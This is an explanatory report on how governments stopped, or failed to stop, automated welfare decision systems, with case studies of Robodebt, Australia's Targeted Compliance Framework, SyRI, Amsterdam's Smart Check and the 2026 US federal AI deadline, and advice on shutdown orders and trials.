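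Several agents may work on the same case, and stopping one may leave the others running on instructions it already gave them. The office therefore needs a list of every agent and its access rights, and a single order that stops them all. To test the order, staff could give it at random points in 50 invented cases, then check that nothing further reached the payment or letter systems and that a caseworker could finish each case from the log. Even if all 50 tests succeeded, the true failure rate could be about 6%, so the office should repeat the test regularly and after every change to the agents or their access.

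## Cases in which governments stopped a system or failed to

Michigan's agency was able to turn off automatic fraud findings in MiDAS, but it took 22 months to do so. Other governments have taken anywhere from a few months to more than five years to stop a system after a credible warning. Four cases are similar enough to compare:

| System | First credible warning of the fault that ended it | Who could stop it | What stopped it | Time from warning to stop | Repayment or correction |
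|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Late 2014, from government lawyers | Ministers and heads of department | A lawsuit, which led the government to drop the method in November 2019 | Almost 5 years | About A$2.4 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and settlements |
| Targeted Compliance Framework, Australia | September 2023, from outside lawyers | The head of the employment department | The department head's order of 4 July 2024 | Almost 10 months | A$872,964 to 604 people by December 2025, with more claims to come |
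| SyRI, Netherlands | 2014, from official advisers on the draft rules | The minister and parliament | A court ruling of 5 February 2020 | More than 5 years | No compensation |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Summer 2023, from the city's own pilot | The city | The city's decision of November 2023 | Less than 6 months | No debts to cancel, because the model only chose applications to investigate |

### Robodebt

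Robodebt began in 2015 as an Australian budget measure. A later public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, traced the idea to the Department of Human Services, which wanted to recover supposed overpayments of benefits from earlier years. Like MiDAS, the scheme averaged people's pay. It spread a year's income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what the person earned in each fortnight.

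Before Robodebt, caseworkers investigated mismatches between tax and benefit records. Under Robodebt, a computer sent the letters and people had to respond through a website. Anyone who could not produce old payslips could end up with a debt based on the average. Carney (2026) explains in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that this reversed the burden of proof and left the debts without real evidence. The royal commission concluded that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm. But as in Michigan, caseworkers would have helped only if they had looked beyond the averages.

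The government received repeated warnings. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging did not fit the law. In 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, including Carney, began setting aside debts based on averages. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. Each ruling settled only one person's debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so most claimants never learned of them. In August 2018 an outside law firm gave the department draft advice that the method was unlawful, and the department never had it finalised. The New Daily (2023) reported evidence to the royal commission that officials had ignored serious questions about the scheme's legality.

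The government stopped the averaging only after it was sued. When Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, the government cancelled her debt, which left the court with little to decide. It also dropped Deanna Amato's debt, but it had already taken her tax refund, and her lawyers continued the case over the interest. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that the government could not defend the method. On 19 November the government stopped raising debts from averages alone, and eight days later it agreed to court orders that Amato's debt was invalid. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* dates the end of the whole scheme to 2020.

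Robodebt raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, according to Carney, and the government had to repay or write off $1.751 billion. Claimants brought a class action in November 2019, which the government settled a year later. The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal* records that the government agreed to repay $751 million with $112 million in interest. The $112 million reached claimants in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

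The royal commission reported in July 2023. In the preface (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023), the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". The court had approved the first settlement in 2021 without seeing what the commission later uncovered, SBS notes, and claimants appealed in September 2024. On 23 June 2026, more than six and a half years after the government gave up averaging, the Federal Court of Australia (2026) set aside part of its 2021 orders and approved a new settlement. About 125,000 people will share $475 million (The New Daily, 2026), an average of $3,800 each.

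Carney describes Robodebt as an almost total breakdown of the checks that tribunals, ombudsman offices and others should provide. The tribunal gave correct answers in individual cases, but nobody in Australia had both the duty to notice that the same answer applied to hundreds of thousands of other debts and the power to stop those debts. Carney thinks later reforms have restored adequate ways to fix individual errors but have done much less about errors that affect everyone in a system.

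### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalises jobseekers who miss appointments, job searches and other required tasks. Private employment providers record demerit points. If a jobseeker collects enough points and the payment agency, Services Australia, judges them capable of doing the tasks, they enter a "penalty zone". There, the first missed task without a reasonable excuse costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. After the third, the person loses the payment, waits four weeks and has to apply again.

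Until April 2022, the law required the official to impose the penalty if there was no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate, for instance when someone missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how officials still decided only whether the person had an excuse. Once they recorded that there was none, the computer cancelled the payment.

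A person therefore took part in each of these decisions, but never considered the question that Parliament had left to human judgement. An auditor who checked only for a named official and a recorded reason would have found both. To catch the error, the auditor would have had to compare each step of the process with the current law.

The employment department, DEWR, had drafted the change without expecting it to affect any process. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the new wording. In April 2021 Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and called a meeting "critically important". DEWR replied that the bill would support existing processes, and the Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia pursued the matter. Later tests checked the software against DEWR's business rules, which contained the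 same mistake.

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. The department's head paused the cancellations on 4 July. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, but concluded that by March DEWR knew enough to act without delay, and that by carrying on it "chose to pass the risk" to jobseekers.

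DEWR counted 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people over about 27 months, or about 36 a month. If the rate was steady, about 360 of the cancellations came after the lawyers' first warning and about 130 after the draft advice. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of people using the main employment service, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

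The pause was also incomplete. Another 45 people lost payments automatically after the secretary's decision, under a separate rule for people who do not get back in touch with their provider. DEWR paused that rule on 24 September 2024. It did not publicly mention the July pause until a data release on 28 November, which gave the impression that the problem had appeared in July and that DEWR had stopped it immediately. In February 2025, a letter to a jobseeker still threatened a cancellation that DEWR had ruled out seven months earlier.

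DEWR found two other errors in the software, one in April 2020 and one in June 2021. Together they kept people in the penalty zone too long and affected 1,165 people. DEWR did not fix them until August and September 2023, and the fixes caused a third error, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte completed a review and could give no assurance about the decisions the system produced.

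DEWR began contacting people about compensation in June 2025, eleven months after the pause. It proposed to repay only those who would have kept their payments if an official had considered their circumstances properly. By 1 December, 604 people had received a total of $872,963.80, an average of about $1,445 each. The Ombudsman called the approach neither fair nor reasonable because the agencies had made the error, yet people had to find old evidence to challenge a refusal or claim for other losses. Nobody had considered those circumstances properly at the time, and after three years it was much harder to reconstruct what an official would have decided. DEWR's test still has some logic, since a lawful decision might also have ended the payment.

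The number affected may be much larger than 964. DEWR paused further penalties in March 2025 because of failures that the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS) says affected more than 10,000 people. The Ombudsman also cites a Guardian analysis that put illegal cancellations above 300,000. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, counts more than 80,000 cancellations, lawful or not, in a single year under the rules that DEWR has since brought back.

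By July 2025, DEWR had paused every reduction and cancellation imposed for failing to meet these obligations. On 26 October 2026, it restarted cancellations for people who do not get back in touch within four weeks and suspensions for refusing work. *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (Duggan, 2026) made this restart conditional on completed system tests. Simon Duggan, now DEWR's secretary, is keeping the remaining penalties paused until safeguards, including human involvement in key decisions, are in place. These penalties should return in early 2027. According to The Point (2026), the government has committed $44 million to repairs, most of it for human decision-makers. DEWR also began sending invitations to claim compensation in October.

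*‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that advocates object to the restart because the government has not shown how it fixed the unlawful decisions. They have a point about safeguards, because in 2022 Parliament told DEWR's secretary to issue rules protecting people who use its digital services, and those rules were still a draft in late 2026. DEWR now promises that the secretary will stop decisions immediately if there are reasonable concerns about their legality. If DEWR had followed that policy in 2023, it would probably have paused the cancellations months earlier.

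### SyRI and the Dutch childcare-benefits model

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) combined personal data from Dutch public bodies, such as work, tax, benefit and debt records, to identify people who might be committing fraud. Official advisers had criticised the breadth of the data in 2014, before the rules took effect. Several civil society groups and two individuals sued in 2018. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so the court could not verify how SyRI selected people, and people did not learn that it had processed their data. The government did not appeal. The groups challenged the law behind the system, so unlike the Australian claimants, they did not have to wait for someone to receive a false debt.

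The Dutch tax administration also used a learned model to choose childcare-benefit claims for checks, with nationality as one of its risk factors. Suspected parents could have to repay a whole year's benefit over a small error. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the administration's treatment of a group of parents, and one of the administration's own lawyers advised compensating them, but the highest administrative court upheld the harsh repayment rule until October 2019. Reporters at Trouw and RTL Nieuws and a few members of parliament kept up the pressure. In 2020 the data protection authority found the use of nationality discriminatory, and in January 2021 the government resigned over the scandal. It offered affected parents at least €30,000 each. It is unclear what a faster off-switch would have achieved, because the early warnings concerned the treatment of parents rather than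 the model, and much of the harm came from the repayment rule and the people who enforced it. Carney cites the legal scholar Maarten Bouwmeester, whose research attributes similar failures of oversight in several countries to secrecy, complicated appeals and a lack of legal aid.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took far more care with its model, Smart Check, which scored welfare applications on 15 features and sent any with a score above 0.56 to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform its caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results at each stage.

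The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured bias by the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, and found a clear bias against people with a migration background. It then trained the model again, changing the weight of past cases. Among cases that had deserved investigation, those of people with non-Western nationalities now counted for less and those of people with Western nationalities counted for more. Among the other cases, the city did the reverse. The correction worked on paper but not in live use:

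| Stage | Who was more likely to face a wrong flag |
|---|---|
| Original model, before live use | Non-Dutch citizens, by 30% compared with Dutch citizens; people with non-Western nationalities, almost twice as likely as those with Western ones |
| Corrected model, before live use | Almost no difference between Western and non-Western nationalities |
| Corrected model, live pilot of June to August 2023 | Dutch citizens compared with non-Dutch citizens; women, by 22% compared with men |

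The 30% figure depends on the city's choice of measure. For the original model, Lighthouse Reports calculated several others:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |

By the second measure, among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants were about 70% more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones. By the third, the model's flags were less reliable for Dutch people. The correction narrowed the gap on the city's own measure but widened it on the third and increased the bias against full-time parents. An office that chooses one measure should therefore still watch the others.

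The pilot also failed at its main purpose. Investigations increased, but the chance of each one finding a problem barely changed. The training data was probably part of the cause, because more than half the cases in it had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but would not necessarily have removed the new bias. The city dropped the model in late November 2023.

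The city's openness helped outsiders understand the failure. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in 2023, the city supplied them immediately, according to the newsroom's *The Limits of Ethical AI*. In its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, the city had promised to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents, and had claimed that the model treated people more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic. The pilot could not test that claim directly because the model replaced the old process entirely. If the city had left a random tenth of applications with caseworkers, it could have compared the two over the same months. The city also could not fully reproduce some of its earlier data, even though it had documented the project unusually well.

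### The American deadline of 3 April 2026

US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply Vought's minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports what happened after its reporters contacted 28 agencies:

| Outcome | Agencies and uses |
|---|---|
| Paused, retired or withdrawn from use | Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment. State retired one pilot. |
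| Reclassified as not high-impact | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reclassified a records system, and Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools. |
| No information on an appeal process | State's two remaining high-impact uses |
| Other practices incomplete | NASA had not finished an independent review or its monitoring plans for its one high-impact use. The EPA's one deployed high-impact use did not meet every requirement. |
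| No updated inventory and no reply to FedScoop | Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security |

The deadline had some effect. Veterans Affairs completed the required entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies. But agencies could also meet the deadline by changing how they labeled a use. Energy's decision may be reasonable, since giving staff access to a general office assistant does not make it a principal basis for anyone's benefits. An outsider cannot judge that without knowing what staff use it for. The General Services Administration's inventory did not classify uses by risk.

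The agencies that published nothing were few but important. One was the Department of Homeland Security, whose officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match their faces against a database. The department had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept this as an excuse, because agencies had known the deadline for a year and similar requirements went back to March 2024.

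In *Compliance Is Not Protection*, Okwei (2026) cites a Brookings analysis that found more than 85% of the high-impact AI systems in the 2025 federal inventory lacked key safeguards. The inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact, so about 380 systems would have lacked those safeguards. FedScoop's reporting identifies only a handful that agencies withdrew. Many agencies may have added the missing safeguards in time, but an inventory entry shows only that an agency claims to have done so. Okwei wants audits to test the systems' results instead of the paperwork, by comparing refusals, delays and fraud flags between groups of claimants.

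### Who stopped the systems, and whether trials end sooner

Courts ended SyRI and forced the end of income averaging under Robodebt. DEWR and Amsterdam stopped their own systems, though DEWR did so only after outside lawyers had found the fault. Press reports alone did not bring about the stop in any of the four cases in the first table. Journalists did help to expose the Dutch childcare scandal, and press scrutiny of Australia's compliance framework grew while DEWR was still saying little about its pause. Agencies do not act only under pressure, but the two that acted on their own both had evidence that was difficult to explain away. DEWR had a lawyer's draft advice, and Amsterdam had the results of a pilot.

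Amsterdam's trial ended much sooner than the systems already in full use. It had stated aims and a point at which the city had to decide, although Lighthouse Reports describes no numerical limits that would have ended it automatically. The city also had less to lose by stopping, because it had no false debts to refund and still had caseworkers who could screen applications. The Australian government had put Robodebt in its budget, so ending it meant giving up expected savings and admitting that it owed people money. One city's pilot can't show how much of the difference came from the agreed decision point.

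A trial more reliably limits the harm while managers decide. In the invented office, reviewers who catch half of the 480 wrong terminations let 240 through each month. Over a ten-month delay like DEWR's, the office would wrongly end 2,400 payments. If it tested the system on 5% of proposals instead, reviewers would miss about 12 errors a month, or 36 in a three-month trial. Before starting, managers could agree to end the trial if reviewers catch fewer than half of the seeded errors, or if entitled people in one group are far more likely than those in another to face a wrong proposal.

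These cases also give too gloomy a picture of how agencies behave. Robodebt became famous because it ran for years and harmed hundreds of thousands of people. An office that notices a bad wage file and stops using it the same day prompts no royal commission and may leave no public record. FedScoop does not name the uses that the US Department of Labor paused or discontinued, and DEWR did not disclose its own pause for almost five months. If agencies published the date, cause and length of every suspension, others could learn from the stops that worked.
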